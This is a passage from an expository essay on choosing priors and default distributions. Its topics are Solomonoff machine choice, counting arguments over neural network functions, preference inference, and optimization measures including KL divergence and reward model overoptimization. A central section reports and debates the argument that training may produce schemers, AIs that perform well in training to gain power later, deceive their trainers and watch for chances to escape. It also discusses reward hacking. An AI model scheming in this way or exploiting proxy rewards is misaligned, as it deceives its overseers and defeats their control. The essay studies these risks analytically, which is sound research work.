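Another proposal is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine. Leike and Hutter object that this merely moves the choice to the standard machine. Their constructions also suggest that a limit on translator length would have to be strict to exclude the dogmatic machine that makes AIXI passive. With ε at 0.01, that machine needs only about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The translator in the other direction mainly has to describe ε and the policy, and "always do nothing" has a short description.

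A language with very few rules leaves less room to hide a million-bit string or a favored policy. One candidate is binary lambda calculus. In lambda calculus, everything is a function, and a program can only define functions, apply them and refer to their inputs. According to *Very Simple Chaitin Machines for Concrete AIT*, John Tromp created the binary version after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had called lambda calculus elegant but too slow to use. Tromp wanted to study program lengths as actual numbers, without unknown constants. In binary lambda calculus, the function that returns its input unchanged takes four bits, 0010.

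A short definition does not make a language neutral, because the definition is short only in some notations. Lambda calculus has a few rules about functions, and a small Turing machine has a few rules about reading and writing symbols on a tape, but they give the same hypothesis different lengths. Even binary lambda calculus needs further conventions, because in its ordinary form one complete program can be the beginning of another, which allows the total weight of all programs to exceed one. The main advantage of binary lambda calculus is that anyone can inspect the whole language and calculate the same lengths.

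#### Agreement and convergence

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes that everyone agree on one machine as a Schelling point, an option people settle on because they expect others to do so. Individuals could still use their preferred languages through interpreters, and the theory would explicitly count the information in those interpreters. The paper argues that the exact choice of machine matters little if the machine keeps the constants in the proofs small. Agreement on a machine would make results comparable, but it would not give anyone a reason to believe the predictions, since a community could also agree on a dogmatic machine.

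If two communities use different machines but share data generated by a computable process, the predictions of both converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. This result doesn't give a time by which they will be close, and Sterkenburg adds that for any two of these predictors there are particular sequences on which their predictions never converge. Two communities of agents might not share data at all, because different priors can lead them to take different actions and make different observations.

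We could average over all universal machines instead of choosing one. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) proves that every such average is a Solomonoff prior on some universal machine, and that every Solomonoff prior can be written as such an average. Averaging still requires us to choose the weights on the machines.

But data can change these weights. Young's method starts with weights over machines and updates them on a set of separate sequences, favoring machines under which those sequences were likely. If the process that generated the data has an initial weight of 2^(−50), the method's total extra loss is less than 50 bits, however many sequences there are. Over 1,000 sequences, that averages less than 0.05 bits per sequence. The method is incomputable, like Solomonoff's prior. It can also correct the initial weights only where the data distinguish between machines.

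#### Results that hold for every machine

Some recent work avoids choosing a machine by keeping only results that hold for every machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes a theory that uses algorithmic probability but predicts only what holds for every universal machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that Solomonoff's prior replaces an arbitrary choice of beliefs with an arbitrary choice of machine and encoding. It proves that, for any machine, the prior includes universes in which an agent and its environment share structure to an arbitrarily high degree. This approach works for general theorems, but an agent that has to act needs specific probabilities, which differ between machines.

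### The dispute over the prior's value

Critics of Solomonoff's prior object that the choice of machine is arbitrary and that nobody can compute the prior. Defenders can answer the first objection by pointing out that different Solomonoff priors converge, and the second by proposing a computable approximation. Sterkenburg recounts a dilemma from the philosopher Neth, who argued in 2023 that defenders can't give both answers together because computable approximations need not converge.

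The reason goes back to an argument by Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never does better than guessing on it. Another predictor might get almost every bit right. For example, if a predictor always gives both bits a probability of 1/2, the sequence can be all zeros. A second predictor that detects repetition soon becomes nearly certain of each zero, so the two predictors' probabilities never converge.

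The strongest defense is that the prior is an ideal, which Solomonoff called a "gold standard". Philosophers often study standards of rationality that no human can meet, and such standards can still show the direction of improvement. One can approximate the prior by limiting how long programs run and how many are considered, and the approximation converges to the prior as resources grow without bound. Every other Bayesian method also needs someone to choose a prior. Solomonoff's at least guarantees that, on any machine and any data, its total loss exceeds that of each computable predictor by no more than a fixed amount. And when the data run to billions of bits, a translator of a few thousand bits makes little difference to average loss.

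Sterkenburg replies that an ideal of this kind gives almost no guidance. For any computable method, we can define a universal machine that runs only that method within the chosen limits, so every existing method already approximates some Solomonoff prior. None of these approximations has the ideal's distinctive property of eventually predicting well on every computable sequence. The only guidance left is to include as many hypotheses as possible.

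He also questions whether simplicity explains the prior's success. The guarantee on total loss follows from giving every computable predictor some weight, whether or not shorter programs get more. Many other kinds of random input yield the same set of priors as fair coin tosses, even though they don't make a program's probability depend simply on its length. Proofs that the prior predicts well therefore don't show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

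The guarantee is valuable for long-run prediction, but it cannot justify particular odds between two hypotheses on limited data. Defending such odds also requires an argument for the language. Sterkenburg suspects that arguments for a most natural machine are really arguments for an inductive bias, an assumption about which patterns are likely. For example, someone who prefers a language because the known laws of physics are short in it is relying on evidence about the world, which they can state and test directly.

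## Counting arguments about what training produces

Some people predict whether advanced AI will have dangerous or safe goals by counting how many possible systems of each kind would fit the training data. They conclude that training will probably produce the more numerous kind. A count gives a probability only if we also know how likely training is to produce each system, so these arguments need a reference distribution over possible systems.

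### Carlsmith's argument for scheming

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, defines a schemer as an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. The strict version of the counting argument has four steps:

1. Non-schemers that perform well in training need fairly specific goals. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, a non-schemer has to want the coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
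2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because doing well in training helps it gain power to pursue that goal later. (This assumes that scheming would work.)
3. So there are "more" schemers that perform well than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Steps 3 and 4 both depend on a weighting. Both kinds of goal can be subdivided endlessly, so "more" in step 3 has no meaning until someone chooses a measure, as Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote. Step 4 then assumes that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, is equally likely to select each individual model. SGD repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's parameters to reduce its errors on a batch of examples.

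Carlsmith doubts step 4. If Bob's neighborhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and we don't know which food Bob prefers, we can't infer much from the count about where he ate. Training could also overcome a very large ratio. If there were 2^100 schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, but SGD favored the non-schemer and each step could halve the remaining goals, 100 steps would be enough.

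Carlsmith therefore gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so without a strong reason to think training will avoid them all, the possibility deserves substantial weight. This version doesn't assume that all outcomes are equally likely, but it also doesn't give a specific probability. Carlsmith puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed and somewhat better-than-human model trained by standard methods, a judgment that also draws on other arguments.

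### Weighting functions and weighting parameters

Nobody can list all possible minds, but we can compare weightings exactly for a very small network, such as a single artificial neuron whose input x is 0 or 1. The neuron outputs 1 if wx + b is above zero and 0 otherwise, where w and b are the parameters that training would adjust. It can compute four functions: always output 0, always output 1, copy the input, and flip the input.

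| Weighting | Each constant function | Copy and flip, each |
|---|---|---|
| Every function equally likely | 25% | 25% |
| w and b drawn from the same bell curve around zero | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| The same, but with w spread eight times as widely as b | 27% | 23% |

Random parameters favor the constant functions because the output depends on the input only if w has the opposite sign from b and a larger magnitude. The last row shows that "random parameters" is not fully specified until we choose a distribution for them.

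With seven inputs, the weightings differ enormously. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and a Boolean function assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used a network with two hidden layers of 40 neurons, which can express almost all of these functions. They drew its parameters at random up to 10 billion times and recorded the resulting functions. Some functions came up many times, although the chance of seeing even one function twice would be less than 1 in 10^18 if all functions were equally likely.

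The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. This formula gives the most common function a probability of 1.1%, about 4 × 10^36 times what it would be if all functions were equally likely, and the top 1,000 functions a combined probability of about 8%. It also implies that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but 10 billion samples are enough to confirm only the upper part of that range.

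The common functions were simple in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of 128 outputs. Other complexity measures gave similar results, although they differed in which regularities they detected.

Valle Pérez and colleagues found that changing the distribution of the parameters hardly affected the overall curve, but later work found cases where it does matter. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) reports that, among functions that output 1 equally often, drawing parameters from a uniform distribution favors simple functions less than drawing them from a normal distribution. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues used a ten-layer network with a different type of neuron and increased the spread of its random weights eightfold. The simplest functions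 were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but networks that started from these more widely spread weights generalized much worse after training when the target function was simple.

The same experiment included a learner that weighted all functions equally. It was given the correct outputs for 64 of the 128 input combinations and chose at random among the 2^64 functions that fit them. It did no better than chance on the other 64 combinations, because exactly half of those functions give the correct output for any one of them.

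Weighting by parameters is not always the right choice. *Correcting hidden sampling biases in null models of canalizing Boolean networks* (2026) treats the same discrepancy as an error. It concerns functions in which one input can settle the output by itself, and replaces uniform sampling of parameters with uniform sampling of functions to avoid overrepresenting some types. For neural networks, the case for weighting by parameters is that training starts from random parameters and adjusts them.

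### Random parameters compared with gradient descent

We need an experiment to find out whether this weighting predicts what SGD produces, because developers don't draw parameters at random until a network fits the data. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a network with SGD a million times, from different starting points, to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Each time, they recorded how the trained network labeled 100 test images. They compared these results with an estimate of how randomly drawn networks that also fit the 10,000 training images would label the test images.

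There are 2^100 ways to label the test images, but the same few tens of labelings made up 90% of the probability for both SGD and random parameters. The 913 labelings that appeared under both methods accounted for 97.7% of SGD's probability. The average error was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for random parameters, whereas only about 1 in 10^25 of all possible labelings has three errors or fewer. The estimate for random parameters relied on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

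One later study found that networks with randomly drawn parameters generalized worse than SGD-trained ones, while another found that they often did about as well. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the first study had used at most 32 training examples and the second many more. They tested training sets of sizes in between, on networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. They used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many of the weight settings that fit all the training images reach each level of test accuracy. The table gives results for their basic network on handwritten digits. The second column follows from there being ten digits.

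| Training images | Accuracy if all labelings are equally likely | Typical accuracy with random weights | Accuracy with SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 10% | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 10% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

Across three networks and two sets of images, SGD's lead was 17 to 27 points with 30 images and 7 to 12 points with 600, though it didn't shrink with every increase in the number of images. The largest network had about 152,000 weights, so these results may not carry over to modern models, and theory doesn't settle how they would scale. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that random solutions in a simplified kind of network generalize better as depth increases, but finds that they generalize worse as width increases. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, wider networks did better.

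This evidence rules out giving every function equal weight. As a first approximation, it supports weighting each function by how often randomly sampled parameters produce it, with a correction for SGD that is largest when the data constrain the learned function least. That correction could matter a great deal for scheming, because a successful schemer and a non-schemer behave alike in training, so the data do little to distinguish them.

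The summary "training favors simplicity" is too vague to serve as a weighting. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) separates finding out what a training method favors from interpreting that preference as simplicity. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers use several non-equivalent notions of simplicity. Sterkenburg points out that every predictor favors short descriptions in some language. The strength of the preference also varies. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a finding that transformers, the networks behind most language models, favor simple Boolean functions so strongly that they can fail to learn from noisy data.

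### The objection that networks generalize

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, challenge step 4 with a parallel argument whose conclusion conflicts with the success of neural networks. To generalize, a network has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas a network that only memorizes its training data can do almost anything on new inputs. There are therefore "more" networks that memorize, so by this argument we should expect SGD to produce one.

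In one of their examples, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. Among all functions that fit the 992 examples, the share that gets at least half of the other problems right is roughly 1 in 10^(185 million). Networks trained on this task generalize anyway. Networks can also learn the bad solutions, since other researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data.

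Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give possibilities equal probability if we have no reason to favor any of them. A defender could apply the rule to goals but not to behavior, by holding that a model has a separate internal "slot" for its goal and that the goal explains the behavior. Belrose and Pope reply that training a whole network for a task is unlikely to produce such a slot. Belrose later added that this reply is only a fallback, because the counting argument already fails for anyone who rejects the principle of indifference.

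The objection defeats the strict argument, at least if we count functions equally, but it is less effective against the hazy one. Before anyone had tested large networks, it would have been reasonable to give memorization a substantial probability, even though that prediction turned out to be wrong. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a similar middle position, arguing that ignorance about an AI's goals is a reason to be uncertain about them, but not to expect doom with high probability.

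Rejecting a bad argument for scheming also doesn't make scheming improbable. Belrose and Pope put the probability that it emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. To support an estimate that low, they need evidence that training disfavors schemers, and they offer some briefly. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to react sharply to subtle signs that it could escape.

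### Counting parameter settings

Several commenters on the essay replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Simple functions correspond to more parameter settings than complex ones, so a count of parameter settings correctly predicts that networks generalize. The experiments above support this. The reply also provides a definite measure, which is the distribution from which developers draw a network's initial parameters, restricted to settings that perform well in training.

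But the argument for scheming then depends on schemers' share of this measure, which the number of possible goals does not determine. Suppose again that there are 2^100 schemer goals for each non-schemer goal. A model with a given schemer goal may take up less of the parameter space than a non-schemer, because it also needs machinery for long-term planning and deception. If it takes up 2^50 times less, schemers still have 2^50 times as much of the space in total. If it takes up 2^150 times less, non-schemers have 2^50 times as much. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) makes the related point that the individual regions SGD finds need not be especially large if there are many of them.

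*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates such volumes as the chance that randomly drawn parameters would land in the region around a trained network where behavior stays almost the same. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the chance is about 1 in 10^(360 million). Networks that had overfitted occupied smaller regions than those that generalized well, which fits the parameter weighting. The choice of distribution mattered because some regions had infinite volume when every parameter value counted equally, so Scherlis and Belrose also used the distribution from which initial parameters are drawn.

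These methods can't yet compare schemers with non-schemers. The simplest version of the estimate is usually too low by millions of orders of magnitude, while a ratio of 2^100 is only about 30 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimate considerably, but their method measures the region around one known network, and the argument is about all possible schemers together. They also think the claim that real training selects networks exactly in proportion to this weighting is probably false, though they consider weaker versions reasonable.

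### Counting programs by length

Another commenter argued that counting and simplicity are equivalent. The text "The goal is" is shorter than "The goal is helpfulness", but a program that leaves the goal unspecified and takes whatever random bits come next will almost certainly get a goal other than helpfulness. The equivalence holds for a simplicity prior, because each bit that a description leaves free doubles the number of ways to complete it.

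The result still depends on how the language encodes goals. If it spells them letter by letter, eleven random letters spell "helpfulness" about once in 4 × 10^15 attempts. If it has equally short codes for 1,000 concepts, including helpfulness, the chance of picking helpfulness is 1 in 1,000. The second case may be closer to an advanced model because, as Carlsmith observes, schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty and human values. A schemer's description would then be shorter only if pointing to its goal took less code than pointing to another concept. The invariance theorem limits how much a change of language can affect description length, but the limit is too loose to settle differences this small.

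The reply also assumes that every goal fits the training data, because an AI with any goal would give the right answers as part of its scheme. The commenter accepted that this holds only for an AI that can already plan and deceive. A prior that also penalizes long computations would disfavor deception, since the AI must track both the truth and its cover story. The commenter thought this effect might be tiny, whereas Carlsmith expects the disadvantage of the extra reasoning to outweigh the advantage of a schemer's simpler goal. The result of counting program lengths therefore depends on the choice of programming language and on how much running time counts.

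One critic in the same discussion asked what counting adds once we weight goals by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is near 60%. A defender answered that undesirable ways of generalizing outweigh the desired ones under every reasonable weighting. If so, the conclusion would not depend on which reasonable weighting we choose, but nobody in the exchange calculated the balance under any weighting.

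The critic also cited an experiment in which a game-playing agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Putting the coin elsewhere in about 2% of training episodes fixed this, although countless strange goals would also have fit the new data. The agent was far too weak to scheme, so the experiment shows how training selects among simple goals but is little evidence about agents that could deceive their trainers.

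### Inferring preferences with a simplicity prior

A simplicity prior also causes problems when we try to infer what someone wants from what they do. Suppose a person on a diet eats a second slice of cake. They may want to be healthy but have little willpower, want cake and act sensibly, or hate cake and always do the opposite of what would satisfy them.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents the person's preferences, and the "planner" p, which includes the person's biases, turns any reward function into a policy. Observers see only the policy π = p(R). Even if they know π completely, they can find, for any reward function, a planner that turns it into π.

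One might hope that the true pair is the simplest one that fits. The proof that this hope fails goes as follows:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute π by applying the planner to the reward function. The description of π is therefore at most slightly longer than that of any such pair.
2. Some absurd pairs need hardly any information beyond π. One has a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π, with a reward of zero for everything. Another has a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.
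3. These pairs are therefore within c bits of the simplest pair that fits, where c is the number of bits needed for the conversions in steps 1 and 2.

A similar argument applies to the opposite preferences. If we reverse the sign of every reward and use a planner that reverses it back, the policy stays the same and the description length changes by at most c bits.

The theorem requires a language in which the conversions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it fails in a language rigged to encode the true pair as the single bit 0. Ordinary programming languages meet the requirement because the conversions use only basic operations, such as finding a maximum or changing a sign.

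The second dependence is easier to overlook because a difference of c bits is negligible next to the length of a description of human behavior. But that difference can change the prior odds by a factor of up to 2^c. If reversing the signs takes 10 extra bits, the prior favors the true preferences over their opposite by about 1,000 to 1, and no observation can change these odds because both pairs predict the same behavior. In a language where the reversed version is 10 bits shorter, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 the other way. So even when a person's preferences and their opposite have "comparable complexity", the prior can strongly favor one of them, and a small detail of the language determines which.

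Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. They support this with evidence that people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of questions, so any account of someone's biases contains many details that the policy doesn't determine. If they are right, a simplicity prior strongly favors the absurd pairs.

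They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about what people tend to want and how they tend to err, which observation alone cannot supply. Someone could build these assumptions into the language, but the language would then need the same justification. The construction works for any policy, so it also applies to inferring a trained model's goals from its behavior, and developers see only part of that behavior.

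## Choosing the default distribution when optimization is measured in bits

Counting arguments try to predict what a trained system will aim at. Once we know or assume a system's aim, we can also ask how strongly it steers the world toward that aim. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* answers in bits:

bits(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

P is the default distribution, and "good" means good by the optimizer's preferences. The measure uses only the ranking of outcomes, not how much better one is than another.

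The room-tidying robot scored 11 bits when the default chance of a tidy room was 1 in 2,048, and 1 bit when it was 1 in 2. If an action has uncertain results, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, by Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, averages the scores of the possible outcomes. An untidy room scores 0 bits, because every outcome is at least that good. A robot that succeeds on 40% of days therefore averages 4.4 bits under the first default and 0.4 bits under the second.

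Under the second default, this robot makes things worse, perhaps because the housemate now leaves the tidying to it. Without the robot, the room would be tidy on half of days, which averages 0.5 bits. Zero is therefore not the score to expect without optimization. If there are so many possible outcomes that ties are rare, a random draw from the default distribution averages 1.44 bits.

Yudkowsky also interprets the score as how surprised we should be by an outcome if no optimizer were present, so a high score is strong evidence for an optimizer. But a commenter pointed out that if any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer being present, even though the default chance of doing so well is only 1 in 1,024.

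People use defaults in everyday judgments too. Someone who finds a solution obvious gives it a high default probability, so it seems to involve little optimization, even if no chimpanzee could find it. In 2008, Yudkowsky thought many people saw no progress in AI partly because they were comparing machines with a person instead of with chance.

### What a change of default can reverse

Changing the default distribution cannot reverse the ranking of two definite outcomes, because any outcome at least as good as the better one is also at least as good as the worse one. But it can reverse the ranking of gambles. Suppose there are three outcomes, numbered from worst to best. One system always achieves outcome 2, and another achieves outcomes 1 and 3 with equal probability.

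| Default probabilities of outcomes 1, 2 and 3 | Bits for outcome 2 | Bits for outcome 3 | Always 2 | Half 1, half 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.32 | 4.32 | 3.32 | 2.16 |

Outcome 2 scores 77% as many bits as outcome 3 under the second default, where most of the difficulty lies in getting past outcome 1, but only 37% as many under the uniform default. The reliable system scores higher whenever the square of the default probability of outcome 2 or better is less than the default probability of outcome 3.

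The bits behave like utilities, numbers for how much an agent values each outcome. If the outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4 to the system's owner, the reliable system is better, averaging 3 against the gambling system's 2, and the uniform default ranks the two wrongly. If they are worth 0, 1 and 4, the gambling system is better, averaging 2 against 1, and the other default ranks them wrongly. Yudkowsky's measure cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only the order of the outcomes.

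### Measures that use utilities

An obvious repair is to include the utilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries asking what share of the default's expected utility comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, counting utility from the worst possible outcome. With a uniform default and utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome accounts for 4/7 of the total, which gives 0.81 bits. But if we add an outcome with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of occurring, the score rises to 1.58 bits. (The post describes this flaw as making the score arbitrarily low, but under its definition the score approaches Yudkowsky's.)

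MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then set out six formal requirements for a better measure:

- Small changes in the default, the action's results or the utilities change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
- An action with the same expected utility as the default scores zero.
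- An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
- Tossing a coin to choose between two actions scores the average of their scores.

They also wanted the measure to be interesting and not weird, and found that the six requirements leave little room for this. By the last requirement, an action's score is an average of scores for individual outcomes. By the fifth, those scores rank all gambles in the same order as the utilities. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two sets of numbers that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero and their unit. The scores are therefore just the utilities again, with a new zero and unit. One example is

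score = (expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are two fixed outcomes that supply the unit.

A measure of this kind always ranks actions by expected utility, so changing the default can change the sign of a score but not the order of the actions. If a tidy room counts as 1 and an untidy room as 0, the robot that succeeds on 40% of days scores 0.40 when the default chance of a tidy room is 1 in 2,048 and −0.10 when it is 1 in 2.

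The unit can also depend on the default. One commenter suggested measuring optimization in standard deviations of utility under the default, the unit Laidlaw and colleagues use for gains in their bound on true reward. In that unit, a robot that always tidies the room would score 45 under the first default and 1 under the second.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related criticism of Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. A single reference policy gives no scale for distinguishing slightly worse performance from much worse.

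Some readers rejected the requirements themselves. One compared taking a menial job with successfully robbing someone at gunpoint. Under the requirements, the job must score higher if it pays more, even if the robbery is harder to pull off. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's requirements suit someone who wants to credit only useful optimization, but a measure of difficulty would have to drop at least the fourth and fifth.

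### Least disturbance and shortest description

Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up the requirement about coin tosses instead. It treats KL divergence from the default as a measure of disturbance, and scores an action by the least disturbance that could have achieved a result at least as good:

score = the smallest KL(default||p′), over every distribution p′ with at least the action's expected utility

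An action that changes a great deal for a small benefit gets no credit for the unnecessary change. If an action lowers expected utility, its score is negative, with a magnitude equal to the least disturbance needed to bring expected utility back to the default's level. This measure satisfies the first five requirements.

The order of the two distributions matters. Garrabrant's version puts the default first, whereas a KL penalty puts the trained model first. The table shows both orders for the robot.

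| Robot's success rate | Default chance of a tidy room | Yudkowsky's score | Garrabrant's score | Garrabrant's score with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 2,048 | 10.9 bits | 6.6 bits | 10.8 bits |
| 99% | 1 in 2 | 1.0 bits | 2.3 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 100% | 1 in 2,048 | 11 bits | infinite | 11 bits |
| 100% | 1 in 2 | 1 bit | infinite | 1 bit |

For a robot that succeeds 99% of the time, switching defaults divides Yudkowsky's score by 11 and Garrabrant's by less than 3. But Garrabrant's score depends heavily on how often the robot fails. Under the first default, cutting failures from 1% to 0.1% raises Garrabrant's score by 3.3 bits and Yudkowsky's by only 0.1. If the robot never fails, Garrabrant's score is infinite, because an untidy room has zero probability with the robot but not under the default.

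With the order reversed, a robot that always succeeds gets the same score as under Yudkowsky's measure. The least disturbing way to reach a given expected utility then has the same form as the optimal policy under a KL penalty, with utility in place of reward.

John Wentworth's proposal, in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), has no default distribution. To optimize a system, on this account, is to reduce the number of bits needed to describe its state in a particular code. The code comes from the utilities. Give each outcome x the probability

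m(x) = 2^(u(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The best code for these probabilities uses −log₂ m(x) bits for outcome x, which equals log₂ Z − u(x). Every extra unit of expected utility therefore shortens the average description by one bit, so maximizing expected utility and minimizing description length are the same task.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that utilities have no natural unit, which is a difficulty for Wentworth's measure. Tidying a room saves 1 bit if we count a tidy room as worth 1 more than an untidy one, but 10 bits if we write the same preference as a difference of 10. The measure therefore requires us to choose a unit of utility instead of a default distribution.

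One commenter suggested that the unit might be based on how real systems behave. Many of them choose better options more often without always choosing the best one, so the unit could reflect how small a difference in utility can be and still affect their choices. For a policy that is optimal under a KL penalty, β sets this scale, but the policy's choices also depend on a reference policy.

### Divergence from the initial model

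Researchers who train language models have a concrete default, the model before training. They often use KL divergence from it to measure how much optimization has taken place and to limit risk.

The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose individual replies are rare and no two have the same reward. Rank the replies by reward, and let u be the share of the reference's probability on replies with a lower reward. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of this density gives

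KL(best-of-n||reference) = log n − (n−1)/n

At n = 16, this is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. The same policy averages 4.88 bits by Yudkowsky's measure, with the same reference as the default. For general n, this average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n nats. The table also includes the divergence in the opposite order, n − 1 − log n nats, which appears in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

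| n | KL(best-of-n‖reference) | Expected Yudkowsky score | KL(reference‖best-of-n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 1.44 bits | 0 bits |
| 4 | 0.92 bits | 3.01 bits | 2.33 bits |
| 16 | 2.65 bits | 4.88 bits | 17.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 10.8 bits | 1,431 bits |

So a figure in bits is incomplete even when we know the reference. The last column grows quickly because best-of-n makes bad replies extremely rare, while the average in that column weights those replies by their probability under the reference.

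Many papers treated the formula log n − (n−1)/n as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a model gives two answers equally often, and one is better. At n = 16, the best-of-n policy picks the better answer in all but 1 of 65,536 cases, and its divergence is 1.00 bits, while the formula gives 2.65. However large n is, the divergence cannot exceed the negative logarithm of the best answer's reference probability. If the reference already gives the best answer 90% of the time, the limit is 0.15 bits.

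Beirami and colleagues also prove that the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ nats, where δ is the highest probability of any single reply. At n = 16, if no reply has a probability above 1 in 100,000, the error is below 0.005 nats. The formula is therefore reliable for long texts but not for multiple-choice answers. Beirami and colleagues provide an estimator for cases where it fails.

#### Comparing training methods by KL

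Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested whether KL divergence measures optimization consistently across methods. A large "gold" reward model took the place of human judges, and smaller proxy reward models learned from its preferences. The researchers then optimized language models against the proxies, either by best-of-n or by RL, and tracked the gold reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves:

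- Best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − γd)
- RL: gold reward = d(α − γ log d)

The constants α and γ depend on the method and the proxy. With both methods, gold reward rises and then falls as the policy exploits the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

RL needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to push it past its peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL gives clear trends within one method but should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes to a policy increase its divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially and add little divergence.

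For example, suppose a policy earns the same reward as best-of-16 sampling but also writes every reply in a style that the reference uses once in 1,000 replies, regardless of quality. The style adds about 10 bits, so the total divergence is 12.6 bits instead of 2.65. Counting only the least divergence needed for a result, as Garrabrant suggests, would exclude the style's 10 bits, but it requires knowing how rewards are distributed under the reference.

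Proxy reward was a better basis for comparison. At equal proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although RL at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and later reached a higher peak in gold reward. This comparison works only between policies optimized for the same proxy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the RL formula also fits DPO and similar methods. With win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

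Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their model, rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the reference policy chooses replies without regard to reward. The most that any policy can gain over the reference is then

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the divergence in nats, M is the number of comparisons between replies, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. At the divergence of best-of-16, K alone limits the gain to 1.92σ, and choosing the truly best of 16 replies gains 1.77σ on average. Best-of-n therefore gains nearly as much as its divergence allows. The gain still depends on the reference, because σ is the spread of rewards among the reference's replies.

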